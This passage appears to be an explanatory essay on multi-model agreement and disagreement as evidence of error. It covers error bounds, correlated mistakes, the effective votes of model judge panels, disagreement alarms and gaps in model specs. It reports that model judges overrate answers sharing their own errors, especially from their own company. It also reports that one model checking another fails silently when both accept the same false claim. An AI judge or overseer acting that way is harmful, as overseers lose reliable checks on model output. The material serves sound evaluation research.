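The second premise fails when a question is ambiguous. If one model gives the population of the city of Paris and another gives that of the urban area, they have answered different questions. A question that looks precise can also depend on a definition. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four open-weight models search American companies' annual reports for numerical limits that lenders set on a borrower's finances. When all four found none, that answer was wrong about 5% of the time by Gun's definition of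 a limit, but only about 1% of the time by a narrower one.

If the answer to a question changes with time, the question needs a date. A model trained mostly on older text may answer that the European Union has 28 members, while another answers 27, the number after the United Kingdom left in 2020. If the question is about membership after that date, the first model is wrong only because its information is out of date. But if a researcher asks one model in September and the other in November who won the latest Nobel Prize in Literature, the models can name different people and both be right, because the Swedish Academy usually announces the prize in October. Answer keys also go out of date, and a grader using one written in 2019 would mark 27 as a mistake.

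The third premise requires the answers to differ in content. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes a chemistry question for which four models calculated an enthalpy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kJ per gram. If one model had answered in kJ per mole and another in kJ per gram, a program that compared the text would have recorded their equivalent answers as a disagreement.

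### What follows without an answer key

Suppose that every item in a test satisfies the first two premises. Whenever A and B differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate D can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

D ≤ e(A) + e(B)

The models' mean error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. If they differ on 30% of items, their mean error rate is at least 15%.

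The exact relation shows what the bound leaves out:

D = e(A) + e(B) − w − s

Here w is the share of items on which both models are wrong, and s is the share on which they give the same wrong answer. The bound is exact only if the models are never wrong together. In Ding's study, gpt-4.1 agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 48 to 63% of 46 GPQA questions, depending on the Claude model, so the lower bound on a pair's mean error rate ranged from 18.5 to 26%. By the answer key, gpt-4.1 was wrong on about 52% of questions and Opus 4.7 on 42%, so their mean error rate was about 47%, well above the bound.

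When more than two models answer a question that has one correct answer, the number that are right can't exceed the size of the largest group that gives the same answer. If two of four models agree and the others each give a different answer, at least two of the four must be wrong.

The number of times a model uses each label can also limit how many of its answers could be right. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of replies and called only three of them a tie. If eight were really ties, it labelled at most three of those correctly. A program can repeat this check for every possible mix of right answers and raise an alarm if none would allow all the models to meet a chosen standard. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) notes that this reasoning can also help when an answer key exists but may be wrong. The check can prove that at least one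 model falls short of the standard, but not that any model meets it.

Disagreement becomes a less useful sign of error as models improve. Two models that are each right on 95% of items can disagree on at most 10% of them, the sum of their error rates. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%. On a benchmark that models have nearly solved, a few ambiguous items could therefore account for much of the remaining disagreement.

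### Similar scores, different mistakes

Yang and Wang's *Benchmark Illusion*, from February 2026, shows how far models with similar scores can differ. It covers 448 GPQA questions as well as MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers to 16 to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32% of the GPQA questions. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so a pair's mean error rate must be at least half its disagreement rate. On MMLU-Pro, that minimum ranged from 8 to 19% across pairs.

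Yang and Wang took the answers from the creators of MMLU-Pro and from HELM, a public collection of test results. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones do better. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports 85% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions. Two models with that accuracy can differ on at most 30% of questions, so their disagreement cannot reach the upper part of the range for the older models.

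Yang and Wang argue that the differences aren't random noise, because the prompts were fixed and the software always chose the top-scoring token. This largely rules out variation from sampling, but another wording might have changed which questions each model got wrong. The argument about error would still apply, because a wrong answer is an error even if another wording would have produced the right one.

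When a researcher uses a model to label data, it matters which items the model gets wrong as well as how many. Yang and Wang demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated patients, about half of whom receive a new antibiotic. The true effect of the drug on the risk of a bad reaction is 1.0 on the logistic scale, which means that it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Three imaginary annotators read the patients' notes and record who had a reaction:

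| Annotator | Mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets 15% of labels wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators produce the worse estimates, because their mistakes depend on whether the patient received the drug. Their error rates add up to 12.6%, so they can differ on at most about one patient in eight. Yet the drug looks much safer in annotator 2's data than in annotator 3's.

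Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies with eight models that anyone can download, including Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gpt-oss-120B. One study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils in first and second grade. The original researchers had estimated the programme's effect on social studies writing at 0.44, using essay scores from trained human graders. When the models scored the essays with the same rubric, all eight estimates were positive, but they ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

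A model's correlation with the human graders did not reliably predict how close its effect estimate was to theirs. Gpt-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation, at 0.73, but gave only a modest effect, while Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect. All eight estimates were below the human one, so averaging them would not have recovered it. It is less clear how much of this disagreement is error, because an essay may not have a single correct score and human graders make mistakes too.

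The other study examined economic news on Russia's largest state television network. Crowd workers had judged whether reports attributed the news to Russian officials, and the original researchers found that such attribution was about 24 percentage points more likely for good news than for bad. Attribution also appeared more likely for good news with labels from Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B, but it appeared more likely for bad news with labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

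Gemma and Gpt-oss-120B gave different labels to 50% of the news fragments. If every fragment had one correct label, their mean error rate would be at least 25%. But deciding whether a report attributes news to an official involves some interpretation, so many of these differences may come from ambiguity. Either way, a researcher who used only one of the models could have published the opposite conclusion without knowing that it depended on the choice of model.

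Boustanifar and Mansouri found a similar problem when they used seven models' scores of company calls to explain changes in share prices. For sentiment and uncertainty, the estimated relation between scores and price changes had the same sign with every model, but its size varied by up to 60%. For some other measures, the sign and statistical significance depended on the model.

### Less disagreement than independence predicts

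A disagreement rate of up to 38% is usually lower than the rate that independent mistakes would produce. Suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly, and their wrong answers are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options. Both are right on 0.7² = 49% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 0.3² / 9 = 1%, so they disagree on the other 50%. This rate falls as accuracy rises, from 62% for two models at 60% accuracy to 36% for two at 80%.

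If two models at 70% accuracy differ on only 30% of questions, the exact relation above gives w + s = 0.30, compared with 0.10 for independent errors. Such models often get the same questions wrong, choose the same wrong options, or both.

More recent models also have correlated errors. Chen tested 15 models on MMLU-Pro, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between two models' errors. At that correlation, two models with 85% accuracy would both be wrong on about 7% of questions and would give different answers on 16 to 23%, depending on how often they chose the same wrong option. If their errors were independent, those figures would be 2% and 27.5%. Two models can therefore disagree on about a fifth of questions and still be wrong on many of the same ones.

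### Disagreement as an alarm

A company that deploys a model usually has no answer key for its users' questions. It could put each question to other models and treat any disagreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong. The usefulness of these warnings depends on both the share of errors they catch and the share of warnings given for answers that are actually wrong. These shares can be very different. If the model is usually right, a warning on every question would catch all the errors, but most of the warnings would be false.

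Liu's results are enough to calculate both shares for a panel of four models. On the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, the panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered each question once, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. The table counts any disagreement among the four models as an alarm.

| Benchmark | Panel answers that are wrong | Questions that set off the alarm | Errors caught | Alarms that are right |
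|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% | 7% | 48% | 20% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 4% | 15% | 91% | 27% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 9% | 10% | 53% | 47% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27% | 47% | 85% | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54% | 52% | 74% | 77% |
| GPQA | 63% | 87% | 95% | 69% |

On MATH-500, disagreement flagged 75 of the 500 questions, including 20 of the 22 that the panel got wrong. The other 55 were false alarms, where some members were wrong but the panel's answer was right. Disagreement proves that at least one model made a mistake, but it doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is wrong.

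How much an alarm tells us also depends on the overall error rate. On MATH-500, a panel answer is about six times as likely to be wrong when the alarm rings as it is on average. On GPQA, 69% of the answers that set off the alarm are wrong, but so are 63% of all the panel's answers, so the alarm adds little information. The error rates for GPQA and MMLU-Pro also look suspiciously high. The panel got only 46% of MMLU-Pro questions right, although Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of its members. Liu's prompts or marking may have made the models look worse than they are, so the results for these two benchmarks deserve less weight.

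Disagreement works less well as a sign of error when there are few possible answers, because wrong models are then more likely to agree. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models, whose versions they don't give, score 996 students' answers to science questions. A fixed cutoff turned the scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. GPT's verdict was wrong for 154 answers, and both other models made the same mistake on 89 of them. Flagging every answer on which the three models disagreed would have caught the remaining 65 errors, or 42%. It would have flagged 155 answers in total, so GPT would have been wrong on 42% of the flagged answers too.

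*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports a similar effect of the answer format. The paper measures each alarm by its AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a right one, counting ties as half (0.5 is no better than guessing). Comparing a model's answer with a second model's gave an AUROC of 0.76 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 0.90 on GSM8K, where answers are numbers. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and are old by the standards of late 2026. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first, so the results don't show how well a weaker model would work as a check.

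Gorbett and Jana also tested a way to detect errors that takes less compute. The second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own, and software measures how improbable each token of that answer is according to the second model. On MMLU, this worked almost as well as comparing answers (0.75), but on GSM8K it worked much worse (0.62).

Asking the same model a question repeatedly can also reveal errors, but it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Ding found that when gpt-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA question in at least 80% of 50 samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model answered consistently, its wrong answers differed more from other models' answers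 than its right answers did. A second model can therefore catch some errors that repetition misses, but not those that both models share.

*Wrong Together* (2026) compared variation between a model's own samples with disagreement between models as signs that a difference found in simulations of human users was invalid. The study used simulations by six models. For five of them, variation between samples was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement between models reached 0.75 to 0.80.

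Even so, discarding the most disputed fifth of the simulated differences reduced the invalid share only from 63.7% to 54.8%, excluding differences for which the test gave no clear verdict. If the discarded fifth contained a fifth of the clear verdicts, about 99% of the discarded differences with clear verdicts were invalid, but they made up only 31% of all invalid differences. On MATH-500, by contrast, treating any disagreement as a sign of error caught nearly every error but raised many false alarms.

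Which of these is better depends on what happens after an alarm. Liu tested a system that asks two models first and consults all four only if those two differ. On MATH-500, it matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 calls per question instead of four. A false alarm in this system adds only two model calls. If a doctor had to review every alarm, 55 false alarms for 20 errors might be too many, unless the errors could seriously harm patients.

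### Confidence after a disagreement

Sometimes a user has only two conflicting answers and no way to check either. Suppose models A and B are both 70% accurate on ten-option questions and make independent errors, as in the earlier example. Learning that B disagrees should lower the user's confidence in A's answer from 70% to 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 42%. B's answer is equally likely to be right, and there is a 16% chance that both are wrong. When two models are equally accurate, neither of their conflicting answers can have more than a 50% chance of being right, however their errors are correlated. But if A were 95% accurate and B 70%, with errors still independent, confidence in A's answer would fall only from 95% to 85.5%.

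Philosophers call this peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well informed and equally likely to be right. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly but calculate different shares, $43 and $45. He argues that each should become about as confident in the other's figure as in their own. Thomas Kelly objects that the quality of the reasoning matters too, so a friend who calculated correctly may be justified in keeping more confidence in their own figure. A user who can follow both models' reasoning can apply Kelly's point by checking that reasoning for mistakes.

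## Why agreement between models is weak evidence of truth

When two models agree, a user has some reason to trust the answer more than if only one model had given it. How much more depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and 64/68, or about 94%, of the agreed answers are right.

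If the errors are correlated, the models agree more often but each agreement means less. For two models with the same error rate e and an error correlation of ρ:

both wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

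In the last row, the models are always wrong on the same questions, so asking the second one adds nothing.

If models' errors were independent, they would rarely coincide on ten-option questions, and 99% of agreed answers would be right. Agreement can therefore be strong evidence in principle, but its actual value depends on how common shared errors are, meaning cases where two or more models give the same wrong answer.

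### Separating similarity from accuracy

Cohen's kappa is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly across the four letters, two models with independent errors have a kappa of about 0.22 if each is 60% accurate and about 0.75 if each is 90% accurate. Kappa corrects for how often each model picks each letter, but not for how often it is right.

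Error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, has a baseline that depends on accuracy. It counts the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Dividing the difference between the observed and expected shares by 1 minus the expected share gives a score with the same form as kappa. For two equally accurate models, this score equals the correlation between their errors, so it is 0.5 in the middle row of the table.

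Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct this. CAPA counts only identical answers as agreement, and its baseline for questions with q options is:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (q − 1)

Suppose two models with 80% accuracy answer four-option questions and are both wrong on 12% of them. Their error consistency is 0.5 whichever wrong options they choose. Their CAPA is 0.54 if they always choose the same wrong option, 0.37 if they do so half the time and 0.19 if they never do. When the models' probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses those instead of the final answers, so two models that choose the same option count as less similar if one barely prefers it and the other is certain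 of it.

CAPA's baseline spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate the baseline from other models. They also leave out questions that both models get right. Their measure starts with the share of the remaining questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer, and compares it with:

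expected = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and h is how often wrong answers from the other models in the study match each other on the same question. In the example above, if the models choose the same wrong option on half the questions they both get wrong, they do so on 6% of all questions, or 21% of those that at least one gets wrong. If h is 0.5, the expected share of those that at least one gets wrong is 5.6%, and the chance-corrected score is 0.17.

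| Measure | Questions it covers | What counts as a match | What the baseline allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | All | Same answer | How often each model uses each label |
| Error consistency | All | Both right or both wrong | Accuracy |
| CAPA | All | Same answer | Accuracy and the number of options |
| Wrong-answer agreement | At least one model wrong | Same wrong answer | Error rates and how tempting the wrong options are |

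Tieman and Markou's baseline helps identify which pairs of models are unusually alike. But a wrong option that every model tends to choose raises h, which makes each pair look less similar. A user who trusts a wrong answer because two models agree on it is misled whether or not those models are unusually alike, so the uncorrected rate of shared error matters more for deciding how far to trust agreement.

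### How often models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

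When two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs chose the same wrong answer more often. Kim and colleagues' regression on the four-option questions predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would match in 60% of these cases, rising to 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models using the similarity metric CAPA, comparing only models from different developers. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

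The questions may explain part of the trend. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on questions that are hard, have a tempting wrong option or have a mistake in the answer key. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend, because Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Mistakes in the answer key can matter a great deal when nearly all models agree. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right, so the models' agreement was better evidence than the key. But such agreement was rare. All 37 models missed 160 questions, and on most of those they split between several wrong answers.

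A model's agreement with itself can also be weak evidence of truth. Ding's data consists of 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. In these samples, 48% of gpt-4.1's highly consistent GPQA answers were wrong, compared with 52% of its GPQA answers overall. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. In a separate test on 48 questions, gpt-4.1 kept the same answer under every order on only 56%.

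Ding compared gpt-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions. On 14 of them, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 also shared 10 wrong answers with gpt-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 shared 6. The sample is small, but at least a third of the answers that gpt-4.1 shared with Sonnet or Haiku were wrong according to the answer key.

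More recent models show the same pattern in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

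Shared error is only one reason the vote did worse than Gemini. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the weakest model's vote counted as much as the strongest's, even though it scored only 58%. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair to all the models, such as two about a resolution that the prompt didn't include.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because 15 programs guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

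Shared error also affects model judges that grade other models without an answer key. A judge that makes a mistake will mark the same mistake as correct in another model's answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

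### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when observations are correlated. If k judges each make errors with the same variance v, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. A smaller number of independent judges would have the same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

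Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent votes.

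Agreement still carried some information. The nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge differed. But if their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. The judges averaged about 68% accuracy. Two independent judges with that accuracy, whose errors fell evenly on the two wrong labels, would be right on about 90% of the answers they agreed on. In this test, unanimity among nine models was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones.

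Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies and the right choice is fixed in advance, it was worth 1.99 votes. Changing the wording or the temperature barely changed the original result, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

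*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on 400 RewardBench questions. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Five small open-weight judges were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

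Each of the three leading models made only about 30 errors, so mistakes in the answer key could account for much of the correlation. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, two models answer all of those correctly, and their real errors are independent. If each model has a measured error rate of 8%, the mistakes in the key alone produce a correlation of about 0.23. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among weaker judges, but a flawed key matters more when real errors are rare.

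Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons, with ten judges voting on each comparison. On one part of RewardBench, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that used one observation per comparison.

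The effective number of votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On RewardBench, adding five weak judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. But the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of questions, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

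### When two models accept the same false claim

Many safety proposals have one model check another's work. The check fails silently if both models accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) express the rate at which this happens in terms of the share of false claims that each model accepts, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

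joint false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they agree in accepting 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model repeats all of the better one's errors, they agree in accepting 5%, which is ten times as many and the highest rate possible. At a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the rate is about 2.5%, so the weaker model rejects only about half of the false claims that the better one accepts, compared with 90% under independence.

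Calculating the rate of joint false acceptance normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without that knowledge, that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate.

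Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the lower bound is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and can't be told apart from correct ones without the answer key. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this is the highest lower bound the verdicts can give without further assumptions.

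They tested the method on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The bound captured 71 to 98% of joint false acceptances, depending on the dataset, but many of these came from the models' general tendency to say yes. After a correction for that tendency, it captured 30 to 78%. With the same correction, 8 to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted on three datasets was false. Without labels, the bound could prove that 2 to 11% was false.

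The method works best on models that contradict themselves. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently could bring the bound close to zero without making its answers more accurate. A positive bound proves that the models share errors, but a bound of zero doesn't rule them out. The proof also depends on every pair having exactly one true claim, which may be hard to guarantee outside arithmetic and similar subjects.

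### Choosing models that fail differently

Combining models from different companies or families may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

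The formula explains why the benefit was so small. With the first type of probe, among families with more than one model, the correlation term was 4.9% for pairs from the same family and 3.8% for pairs from different families. The other term, p₁p₂, depends only on the error rates and stayed at about 5%. Joint false acceptance also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family was a poor guide to which pairs would work well.

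Written verdicts show even less benefit from mixing families. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its data could not show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unstated conventions in the human raters' scoring.

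Tieman and Markou had more success by choosing models on how they write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were with a file compressor. If two texts share words and patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the compressed length, and xy is one text followed by the other. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each text and removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the texts more than their length or mix of characters. They interpret it as a difference in the process that produced the answers, though it measures that process only indirectly.

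Models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The partial correlation was negative on all ten, though its average was a modest −0.22. Adjusting with two stronger measures of similarity in meaning weakened the average to −0.13 and −0.11.

Tieman and Markou then used the measure to select diverse groups of five models without an answer key. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. They also gave slightly more right answers (72.4 against 71.6) and were slightly more likely to reach no majority. This is good evidence that the choice of models in a group matters. However, the study compared diverse groups only with other groups, so it doesn't show that a diverse group beats the best single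 model.

When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on the ones they answered. A different model can outvote a shared mistake under majority rule, but under a stricter rule it often just prevents the group from answering.

### When a panel is worth the cost

A panel is most useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best for the task. On Colombian law, the majority vote lost to the top four models but beat the other 11. Kohli's panel did not beat its best judge on any dataset, but the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Identifying them required an answer key.

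Disagreement within a panel can signal a possible error, but unanimous answers still need occasional checks because the votes can't reveal an error that all the models share. Agreement can also save compute. In Ding's samples, stopping once a model's repeated answers converged used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

Someone who already has a good model can estimate how much others could add. If a system always returns one of its models' answers, it must be wrong whenever they all are. With β as the share of questions on which every model is wrong, Chen gives the largest possible improvement over the best model:

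maximum gain = (1 − β) − accuracy of the best model

On a mixture of four benchmarks, the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 92.3% of questions, and there were 3.3% that all 15 models got wrong. Any vote or selection method could therefore add at most 4.4 points to the best model's accuracy. A real system is likely to gain much less. Chen trained three programs to choose a model for each question, and the best captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini, when asked to choose, picked the best overall model every time and so gained nothing.

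Calculating β requires counting the questions that all the models get wrong, because correlations between pairs don't determine it. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independent errors would predict. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the others. Or all three could never be wrong together, with exactly two wrong on three quarters of the questions and none wrong on the rest. On the competition mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool were wrong on 5.2% of questions, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard model based on pairwise correlations. The ratio is uncertain because only 17 questions were involved.

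A low β on multiple-choice questions can be misleading, because at least one model in a large pool will usually guess correctly. When Chen asked GPQA questions without the answer options, the share that every model missed rose to 12.7%. The test is therefore most informative when the questions have the same format as the real task.

If the possible gain justifies using a panel, a small one is usually enough. Kohli found that five judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. The panel's members should have similar accuracy and make different mistakes. A few hundred questions with trusted answers are enough for a rough check of both. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever the models or the task change.

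## Disagreement as a sign of gaps in a model's written rules

There is no answer key for whether a model should help a user lie to their boss about being ill. The closest substitute is the developer's spec, the written rules for how the model should behave. If two models trained on the same spec respond differently, the spec may not settle the question, and a developer could use such disagreements to find the passages that need work. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a very large scale in 2025.

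### Three things that can be underspecified

When a question is underspecified, like the one about the population of Paris, asking it more precisely removes the disagreement. A spec with gaps, however, permits different responses even to a clear request.

A training process can be underspecified too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a process underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on test data resembling the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Every copy labelled about 76% of ImageNet's standard test images correctly. On the images from 113 of ImageNet's categories, two copies typically chose different labels 24.5% of the time. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same categories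 in more varied settings, they chose different labels 50.9% of the time.

Some of that increase probably happened because the copies were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet images, which left more room for different mistakes. But D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects elsewhere. Copies of BERT, an early language model, had similar accuracy on standard tests but varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. So two models can disagree on a request the spec answers clearly, because their training never covered anything like it.

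A spec can fail to settle how a model should respond to a request for several reasons. Two of its principles may contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found that in OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec, the principle of assuming best intentions often conflicted with safety rules when a user wanted risky information that also had uses in research. The wording may also be vague. OpenAI's models were supposed to take an objective point of view, but it isn't obvious what that means when an internet company asks whether to charge poorer regions less. Or the writers may not have thought of the case.

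Writers can also leave a choice open on purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "decision rubrics", lists of considerations for a model to weigh where no mechanical rule would work. For example, a model acting on a user's behalf is meant to weigh finishing the task quickly against avoiding irreversible steps and keeping its actions in proportion to the goal. Two models could strike that balance differently and both comply. This discretion is not a fault in the document, but it can produce the same pattern of answers as faults such as contradictions, vague wording and missing cases.

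### How the stress test worked

Zhang and colleagues took 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 write user requests that set each pair of values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The models also rewrote each request to make the user lean towards one value or the other. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000.

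Twelve models responded: five from Anthropic (from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Opus), five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All are old by late-2026 standards.

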